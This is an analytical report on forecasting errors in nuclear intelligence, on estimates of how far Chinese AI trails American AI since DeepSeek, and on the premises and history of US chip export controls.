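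### Nutt's theory of past failures

Cullen Nutt's "Proof of the Bomb" (2019) presents a general theory of overlearning, which Bakich (2019) summarises and criticises in *Article Review 119*. Nutt predicts that an agency that recently missed a threat will search harder, take far-fetched possibilities seriously and accept weaker proof, while one that recently raised a false alarm will demand conclusive proof. The theory covers only major failures, meaning those that both the agency and its political masters recognise as damaging or dangerous. These failures change behaviour because agencies fear losing influence and analysts fear being badly wrong again.

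Nutt tests this by comparing how American and Israeli intelligence judged Libya and Syria. After missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies put more resources into tracking A. Q. Khan's network. They concluded that it was supplying a Libyan bomb programme, although they knew little about what was happening inside Libya. They were right, and in December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up the programme. The announcement surprised the Israelis, who had doubted that one foreign scientist could supply a whole programme.

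Israel and the United States reversed roles over Syria, which was building a reactor with North Korea at a site called Al Kibar. Having missed Libya's programme, the Israelis pursued the signs urgently. US intelligence agencies, which had been wrong about Iraq, believed Syria had no nuclear programme and changed their view only when Israel gave them photographs from inside the building in 2007. Even then they had only "low confidence" that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, and repeated pressure from Vice President Dick Cheney did not change their assessment. Nutt finds that the two countries had started with very similar information.

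Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007. Five months later the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that officials had repeatedly told him they knew of no solid evidence of a Syrian weapons programme, according to Commentary's *Fool Me Once*. Hersh raised the possibility that Israel had given its intelligence straight to the White House, bypassing the agencies, as others had done before the Iraq war.

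The theory fits the Syrian case best. In Libya, American and British agencies had been following Khan since at least 1996, so the attacks of 2001 cannot be why they started. Bakich adds that if missing those attacks had made American analysts readier to see threats, they should have accepted the reports linking Iraq to al Qaeda, but they did not. Israeli agencies had apparently believed in Iraq's weapons too, so they had both a false alarm and a miss to learn from in the same year. The theory would have to explain why the miss influenced them more.

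### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

If the quality of the evidence stays the same, lowering the threshold for alarm leads to fewer missed programmes but more false alarms, because the additional cases that cross it usually include both real programmes and harmless countries.

Suppose that 20 of 100 countries have a secret programme, and that analysts sort the evidence on each country into four grades.

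| Evidence | Countries with a programme | Countries without one | Chance of a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 2 | 83 percent |
| Mixed | 6 | 10 | 38 percent |
| Faint | 3 | 20 | 13 percent |
| None | 1 | 48 | 2 percent |

If analysts raise the alarm only on strong evidence, they miss 10 programmes and raise 2 false alarms. If they also raise it on mixed evidence, misses fall to 4 but false alarms rise to 12.

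The better choice depends on what each error costs. Let M be how much worse off a government is if it ignores a real programme than if it acts, and F how much worse off it is if it acts against a programme that does not exist than if it does nothing. If p is the chance that the programme is real, the government should act when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M)

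The threshold is 50 percent if both errors are equally harmful, 25 percent if a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, and 9 percent if a miss is ten times as harmful. If a false alarm is ten times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 91 percent. The total harm from each policy in the example confirms this.

| Raise the alarm on | Missed | False alarms | Errors cost the same | Miss costs 3 times as much | Miss costs 10 times as much | False alarm costs 10 times as much |
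|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 200 | **20** |
| Strong evidence | 10 | 2 | **12** | 32 | 102 | 30 |
| Mixed or better | 4 | 12 | 16 | **24** | 52 | 124 |
| Faint or better | 1 | 32 | 33 | 35 | **42** | 321 |
| Every country | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 800 |

The consequences of a mistake should affect how a government responds to a 38 percent chance, but they do not make the chance any higher. Analysts blurred this distinction in 2002 by calling the evidence compelling, when they could have reported a possible programme and let the president decide whether that possibility was dangerous enough to act on.

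Only better evidence can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. Agencies can therefore improve if they respond to a miss by collecting more information, as Nutt says they do. The CIA instead refused to look up the Italian rocket, which left analysts with a low threshold and poor evidence.

### Which error is worse

The main argument for fearing missed programmes more than false alarms is that a government cannot easily undo another country's bomb. It can negotiate, impose sanctions or threaten force while a programme is under way, but most of these options become weaker or more dangerous once the weapon exists. In 1962 American analysts identified the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they were operational, which probably improved the odds of a peaceful outcome, according to Good Authority. Jervis writes that after the attacks of 2001 American and British leaders also became less willing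 to accept small risks of disaster, and worried more about what Saddam might do in the long run than about what he was likely to do soon.

But missing a programme does only as much harm as early action would have prevented. Israel missed Libya's programme and suffered little for it, because Libya never came close to a bomb. Most other programmes begun since 1970 also failed. According to Good Authority, even the best intelligence does not enable American policymakers to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons.

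The harm from a false alarm depends on how a government responds. The American analysts of 1957–58 wrongly expected Canada and other allies to seek the bomb, which did little harm. Unnecessary export controls waste money and reduce trade, but a government can lift them. A war does far more harm. The false alarm over Iraq did not cause the 2003 war alone, and Jervis thinks Bush would have invaded anyway. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) discusses the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar, who blames leaders more than analysts and notes that the agencies thought Saddam unlikely to use his weapons against the United States unless it invaded. Still, Jervis accepts that belief in the weapons won over reluctant Democrats, Labour politicians and the secretary of state, Colin Powell, and that without it the war would have been harder for Bush to launch.

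It therefore makes little sense to require the same strength of evidence for every response. Suppose that a hostile country's bomb would cause a loss of 100 units and that a programme has a 30 percent chance of producing one, so that ignoring a programme means an average loss of 30. Inspections involve a loss of 1 and halve the risk, which saves 15, so they are worthwhile if the chance that a programme exists is above 1 in 15, or about 7 percent. A war involves a loss of 24 and removes the whole risk, so it is better than doing nothing only if that chance is above 24 in 30, or 80 percent. Even if the programme certainly exists, the net saving is 14 from inspections and 6 from war. War could be the better choice if the loss from a bomb were bigger or inspections were less effective, but it would still require much stronger evidence than inspections.

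Governments may also disagree because the same mistake would harm some of them more than others. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, although, according to The Cipher Brief, Western intelligence agencies still held that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Israel is within range of Iranian missiles and has more to lose than the United States does from missing a weapons programme.

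The alarm after DeepSeek's release in January 2025 made it similarly tempting to assume that newcomers are closer than they look. In the example above, a forecaster who makes that assumption and acts on mixed as well as strong evidence catches six more programmes and raises ten more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, but not if they are equally bad. A single surprise cannot show that the old threshold was too high, because even the best policy for a government that considers misses three times as bad as false alarms still misses four programmes in twenty.

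## DeepSeek and the estimates of how far behind Chinese AI was

In 2024 some well-informed people still thought Chinese AI was two or three years behind American AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 matched a kind of model that OpenAI had first released four months earlier. The forecasting error looks about as large as the one over the Soviet bomb. Later measurements suggest the estimates were badly wrong, but that R1 followed its American rival only a little faster than Chinese models usually did.

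### What people predicted before DeepSeek

The first error was the Chinese government's overestimate of China's progress. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Beijing believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI and might even be ahead, according to *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025). That confidence helped persuade the government to crack down on Chinese technology companies. It regulated them more lightly after ChatGPT, and DeepSeek emerged in those years.

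Westerners then mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated China. In about 2023, Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Eva_B, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, thought China had "neither the resources nor any interest" to compete in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong post written after R1, includes both remarks.

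Other forecasters gave numbers, which are easier to check. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, said on a podcast that Chinese AI was perhaps two years behind. A month later Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, told CNBC that the American lead was two or three years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has since found that from 2023 Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Both men's figures were well above that range, although they may have had more than test scores in mind.

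Schmidt corrected his estimate before DeepSeek became famous, when the evidence for the correction was already public. In mid-December 2024 he told ABC that he had thought the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

The quotations in the LessWrong post cannot show how common the error was, because its author chose them for looking wrong, yet the post treats them as proof of a systematic bias. Leahy replied that he had been describing a race that only American companies were in at the time. Another commenter argued that the main premises still held, since China was short of compute and nobody had denied that it could follow closely.

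In November 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of a commission that advises the US Congress on China, said that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's 793-page report contained no evidence for this. Helberg's claim remains unresolved. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a competitive model, but not that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI.

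### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek released a general-purpose model, V3, in late December 2024, less than a month before R1. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates V3 as equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts the computing in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version made for China to comply with the first American export rules.

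| Stage of training | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 2,664,000 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 |
| Final training to follow instructions | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, which gives a training cost of $5.576 million. It used 2,048 chips, so the main stage of training took about 54 days.

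The reported cost of training DeepSeek's V3 covers only one successful run. It leaves out earlier experiments, staff, data centres and the purchase of the chips, as well as the further training that turned V3 into R1. If an H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the reported figure.

Many people misleadingly compared $5.6 million with American companies' total budgets. Winter-Levy made a fairer comparison with Meta, which had trained its latest system on more than 16,000 chips at roughly ten times the cost.

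Some people suspected that DeepSeek had hidden part of the computing it used. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tested this by applying standard formulas to the published size of the model and its training data. The formulas predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. This makes the reported figure believable, but it doesn't show how many chips the company owned. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the AI site Hugging Face, repeats a rumour that it owned 50,000, which could also be true, since a company can own 50,000 chips and use only 2,048 for one run.

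### A missing record or an unread one

DeepSeek's record was mostly public. The V3 report cites two of the company's own papers from 2024 for the methods that made V3 cheap. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had described a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia chips. Winter-Levy notes that DeepSeek bought most of the chips it used when it was still legal to sell them to China.

The dates are the best evidence that people had not read this record. DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure in December, but the cost did not alarm investors until January, when DeepSeek released R1 and they sold Nvidia. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before then.

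Even a careful reader could have known only part of this in advance. Dozens of Chinese laboratories were publishing papers in 2024, and a reader would have needed a reason to single out DeepSeek. Nobody outside the company could have known from its earlier work how quickly it would reproduce OpenAI's reasoning model. Sheehan says that DeepSeek had an initial version within a couple of months, far faster than Chinese companies had caught up before. The information about V3 and its cost was available before the shock, though few people had read it, but much of the information about R1 was missing until the company previewed the model in November, two months before the shock.

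DeepSeek's papers gave the methods, the number of chips and the test results in plain English. American intelligence had a harder task with Israel in 1958, when Bergmann's remark about a reactor could have meant two things.

### The case that people overreacted

Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, argued that V3 was ordinary progress. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* reports his arithmetic. The cost of training a model to a given level had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the previous year's American ones should have cost three to four times less. He judged V3 somewhat worse than those models, a gap equivalent to halving the compute. Together, the two factors meant that a cost about eight times lower would have been "on trend". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Amodei's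 conclusion that what was new was that a Chinese company had shown the expected savings first.

The weak point in Amodei's argument is his view that V3 was worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the Hugging Face post, he was comparing V3 with a newer version of Sonnet than he implied. If V3 was as good as the original version, the expected saving falls from eightfold to fourfold, and DeepSeek did better than the trend. Amodei also competes with DeepSeek and was calling for tighter chip controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement.

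Investors may also have drawn the wrong conclusion about chips. If each model needs less computing, Nvidia sells fewer chips per model, but cheaper AI may attract so many more users that total demand for chips rises. Sheehan thought in January 2025 that demand could rise or fall. Froman (2025) reports in *DeepSeek* that American technology shares had partly recovered by the end of the same week.

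How much R1 should have changed people's minds depended on what they already believed. It came a little over four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at the short end of the four-to-14-month range of lags that Epoch AI measured. People who already expected a lag of about seven months had little reason to change their estimates. Those who had expected two or three years were right to be shocked and needed to revise their estimates a great deal, though they should have done so earlier.

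### How a lab with less compute catches up

Training becomes cheaper every year because researchers find better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A level of ability that needed a certain amount of compute today would need a sixth of it in a year, and 1/6ᵗ of it in t years. A follower with k times less compute than the leader used can therefore match the leader's model after

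t = ln k ÷ ln 6 years

| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Wait at sixfold a year | Wait at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 months | 6 months |
| A third | 7 months | 10 months |
| A tenth | 15 months | 20 months |

On these numbers, a laboratory with a third of the leader's compute should expect to be seven months behind, which is the average Chinese lag. The formula assumes that the follower learns each new method as soon as anyone finds it, so the lag is longer if the leader keeps its methods secret.

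Outsiders may also have overestimated how much compute the leaders used. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. But Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it to test ideas. A laboratory short of chips finds fewer new methods and relies more on other laboratories' methods. DeepSeek's chief executive has named access to compute as his main obstacle.

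**Cheaper designs.** V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. A common rule puts the training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI lists almost the same number, 3.4 × 10²⁴. If V3 had used all 671 billion of its parameters for every token, it would have needed 18 times as much computation. DeepSeek's engineers also stored numbers less precisely to save memory, and programmed the chips at a low level to work around the slow connections between them. Sebastian Elbaum, one of the specialists Froman consulted, thinks they did this partly because they could not get better chips.

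**Published methods.** OpenAI had shown that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever led to good answers, but it did not explain its method. DeepSeek developed its own and published it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team first trained V3's base version this way without any human examples. The resulting model reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, they began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. Next they trained the model on selected good answers, and they finished with another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful. Once the method was public, any laboratory with a good base model could try it.

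**Learning from a stronger model.** In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and the stronger model can also grade the weaker one's answers. Michael Horowitz, another of Froman's contributors, thought that DeepSeek had built on the outputs of closed models such as OpenAI's, and that being first might therefore bring little lasting advantage.

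Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, thinks distillation clearly explains some of K3's capabilities, but nothing close to all of them.

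In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) looked for the effect of distillation in test scores. On one popular ranking, Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at well-known tests, or the choice to look only at the two fastest Chinese companies. A follower can distil only models it can query, so it cannot copy one that the leader has kept inside the company.

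### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. On this scale the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. In September 2026 the institute reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A gap in points therefore converts into months as follows:

lag in months = 12 × gap ÷ 14

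Seven points on Epoch's scale correspond to six months of progress. R1 scored 139.3, and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scored 141.0, so R1 was about six weeks behind it. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024, and released it in April 2025 with a score of 146.8. R1 was more than six months behind o3. Epoch's margin of error for R1 is about two points either way, or nearly two months.

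The gap did not narrow steadily after the January surprise. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese score in Epoch's table was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0. That difference corresponds to a lag of about seven and a half months.

Government testers measure the lag by finding which earlier American model a new one resembles. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and for GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured skill at breaking into computer systems in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are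 Chinese, so comparing open models with closed ones is close to comparing Chinese models with American ones, but not identical.

| Period or release | Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models, many tests | 7 months on average |
| January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Open-weight models, cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, many tests | 3 months on average |
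| January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models, many tests | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| June 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis ranking | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

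All but one of these figures fall between three and ten months. The gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed somewhat between 2025 and 2026, but there is no clear trend overall.

Evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, compares the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a test of general problem-solving. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) puts the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the gap was 3 percent, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

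The American frontier was also moving quickly. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 160 for Fable 5 in June. That is a normal year's progress in five months, and Chinese models would have had to gain as much to keep the gap from widening. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might be up to nine months behind, and listed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation as the pressures on them.

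### Why the measures disagree

Converting a gap in points to months does not always give the same lag as counting the months directly. Edwards and Emberson found a gap of eight points, which converts to about seven months, but counted a lag of only four months. One reason is that laboratories improve in jumps. Suppose that a leader scores 142 until 1 January and then releases a model that scores 150, while a follower scores 142 throughout. On 2 January the gap is eight points, or seven months of normal progress, although the leader was at the follower's level a day earlier.

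The choice of tests matters more. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was about two months behind American models. CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, included some that no developer could have trained on, and estimated a gap of eight months.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
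| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 78% | 44% |

Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it cannot separate them. CAISI's combined scores were 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about fourteen times the odds, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance.

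A percentage gap such as Bloomberg Intelligence's is even harder to interpret. DeepSeek's 81.1 on LiveBench was 3 percent below Anthropic's 83.4, but a 3 percent gap doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. If the remaining questions are the hardest ones, the last two points may take longer to gain than the previous ten.

Kimi K3 shows how much estimates of China's lag can depend on the test. US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had overtaken the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had toppled the "conventional wisdom" about the lag. A week later, the British and American government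 testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was behind in cyber skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to write software that takes control of a target, K3 never fully succeeded, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

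These long tasks resemble the work companies now give to AI agents, and the lag tends to be larger on them than on short questions. UK AISI found the same with GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven on long ones. It treats the long-task figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests.

K3 probably continued the existing Chinese trend. Its provisional score on Epoch's index was 155.5, which Mowshowitz notes was exactly on the trend line. The estimate that Chinese AI was six to 12 months behind, which people abandoned that week, was at most a little too high, and it was far more accurate than the 2024 estimates of two or three years.

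Unreleased models complicate all of these figures. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, a model about as good as Fable 5, from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April, and the public got Fable 5 in June. A comparison of released models leaves out those months. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum discussion from before K3, one commenter estimated that counting unreleased models would raise the estimated lag to about six months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, though the same commenter thought Moonshot released its models within weeks of finishing them.

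The estimate also depends on which lag a government asks about. A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present ability. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. In July scaling01 put K3's backward-looking lag at about five months, but expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview only in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. People preparing for a dangerous capability to spread need the forward-looking lag, but they are usually given the backward-looking one.

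### Newcomers that arrived and newcomers that did not

xAI was another newcomer that caught up quickly. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, slightly above OpenAI's o3. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, yet Grok 3 scored only two points more than the version of V3 that DeepSeek released in March. A year later, scaling01 counted only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the leading American laboratories, leaving out xAI.

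Other newcomers had comparable money or attention and did not get that far. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build models to rival OpenAI's, and nine months later Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. Many Europeans hoped Mistral, a French company also founded in 2023, would be the continent's contender. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 in May 2025, about ten months behind o3.

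In 2024, investors and journalists in China talked about six "AI tigers": Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. By mid-2026, Z.ai and Moonshot had each released what was probably the world's best open-weight model at the time. Baichuan had turned to medical AI, and 01.AI had stopped training the largest models. Even people looking for Chinese newcomers therefore overrated some of the companies they named and left out DeepSeek, which caused the shock.

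Some of the tigers also took a long time to succeed. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and it released its first GLM model in March 2021, more than five years before GLM-5.2. In 2023, a forecaster could reasonably have listed Z.ai as a failure.

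## What export controls and compute thresholds assume

Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek built their models while the United States was trying to limit their supply of chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. On 7 October the government began restricting exports of those chips to China. Anyone who expects the restrictions to hold back Chinese AI has to accept four premises:

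1. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to build frontier AI.
2. Chinese companies cannot make enough of these chips or get them elsewhere.
3. The gap in chips will last, because American chips will keep improving and Chinese ones will not catch up.
4. Developers with fewer or worse chips will build less capable models.

Governments also use compute to decide which developers to regulate. A compute threshold places safety duties on a developer of any nationality once it trains a model with more than a set number of operations. Such a rule also assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable.

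### How the controls have changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with one another. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 paper from a Washington research institute, explains how Nvidia got around this rule. Officials thought Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip, because Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. But Nvidia could alter a finished chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. It slowed the connections of its best chip, the A100, below the limit and sold it as the A800. With minor redesign, it turned its next chip, the H100, into the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

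Officials realised by December 2022 that the policy would not work as intended, but they did not change the limits until October 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Later changes have both tightened and loosened the limits.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to sell China chips above the limits on processing power and connection speed |
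| October 2023 | New limits cover the A800 and H800. Exporters also need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration extends licensing to most of the world and adds a control on the weights of some closed models |
| April to August 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made to fit the 2023 limits, then allows them again |
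| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce Biden's worldwide scheme |
| September 2025 | It extends the restrictions on listed companies to firms they own, then suspends the extension in November for a year |
| January 2026 | It starts to consider sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote use of chips abroad and requires licences for five more countries |

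The worldwide scheme was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Some exporters apparently thought its end also allowed them to sell to Chinese companies' foreign branches. In May 2026 the Bureau said the 2023 requirement still applied, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The suspension of the September 2025 rule was due to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

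The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches conditions to H200 sales. It caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of the Bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster.

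On 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the rule as covering data centres located in embargoed countries, but the passage it quotes concerns companies "headquartered in countries of concern", which fits the Associated Press account better. Some reports say the rule took effect at once, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says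 it took effect three days later.

### Chips that reached China anyway

Some Chinese companies had bought their chips before the rules existed. By mid-2022, only four other Chinese companies had as many A100s as High-Flyer, DeepSeek's owner. Others bought A800s and H800s legally in the year before the US government restricted those too. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, though this includes chips rarely used for AI. According to CSIS, there was almost no demand for smuggled chips then, since the legal ones were nearly as good.

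Chip smuggling into China grew after October 2023. The Information interviewed people in eight networks smuggling H100s into the country, and each network had evidence of more than $100 million in sales. Some smugglers deceived inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers already sent to China onto other machines. At $100 million per network and $30,000 per chip, the eight networks would have moved about 27,000 chips. That is a large number for one laboratory, but xAI had 200,000 H100s in a single cluster in early 2025.

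Legal sales probably mattered more to DeepSeek than smuggling. The company was rumoured to own 50,000 Nvidia chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that 10,000 of them were H100s, which could never be legally sold to China, and that the rest were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had made for Chinese customers.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect that it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated the company, and Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported chips from Malaysia. The Treasury secretary said that the Commerce Department had restricted exports to Megaspeed too late, and President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.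 Such decisions make China's supply of chips hard to forecast, because it depends on American politics as well as Chinese purchases.

The H200 sales show how much chip exports to China also depend on Beijing. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but that deliveries were negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips under Chinese import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping.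 About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That stock is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each.

Several large Chinese internet companies had nevertheless obtained about 10,000 H200s each, about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. So for most of 2026, the Chinese government was the main barrier to H200s entering China. The belief that Chinese companies cannot obtain enough chips was wrong until October 2023 and has been only partly right since.

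### What China can make for itself

Most of the world's best AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. To make the smallest circuits, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and it is banned from selling them to China. CSIS therefore expected China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, to remain for many years at the 7-nanometre generation of technology, or a flawed version of the next one. ASML's chief executive said the ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

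Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC makes them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. xAI had about that many in one cluster, and each Huawei chip is weaker than Nvidia's best. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but even a figure two or three times higher would not have closed the gap.

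The best evidence for doubting a 10- to 15-year delay is a December 2025 Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. That would be about five years after the report, though mass production would take much longer.

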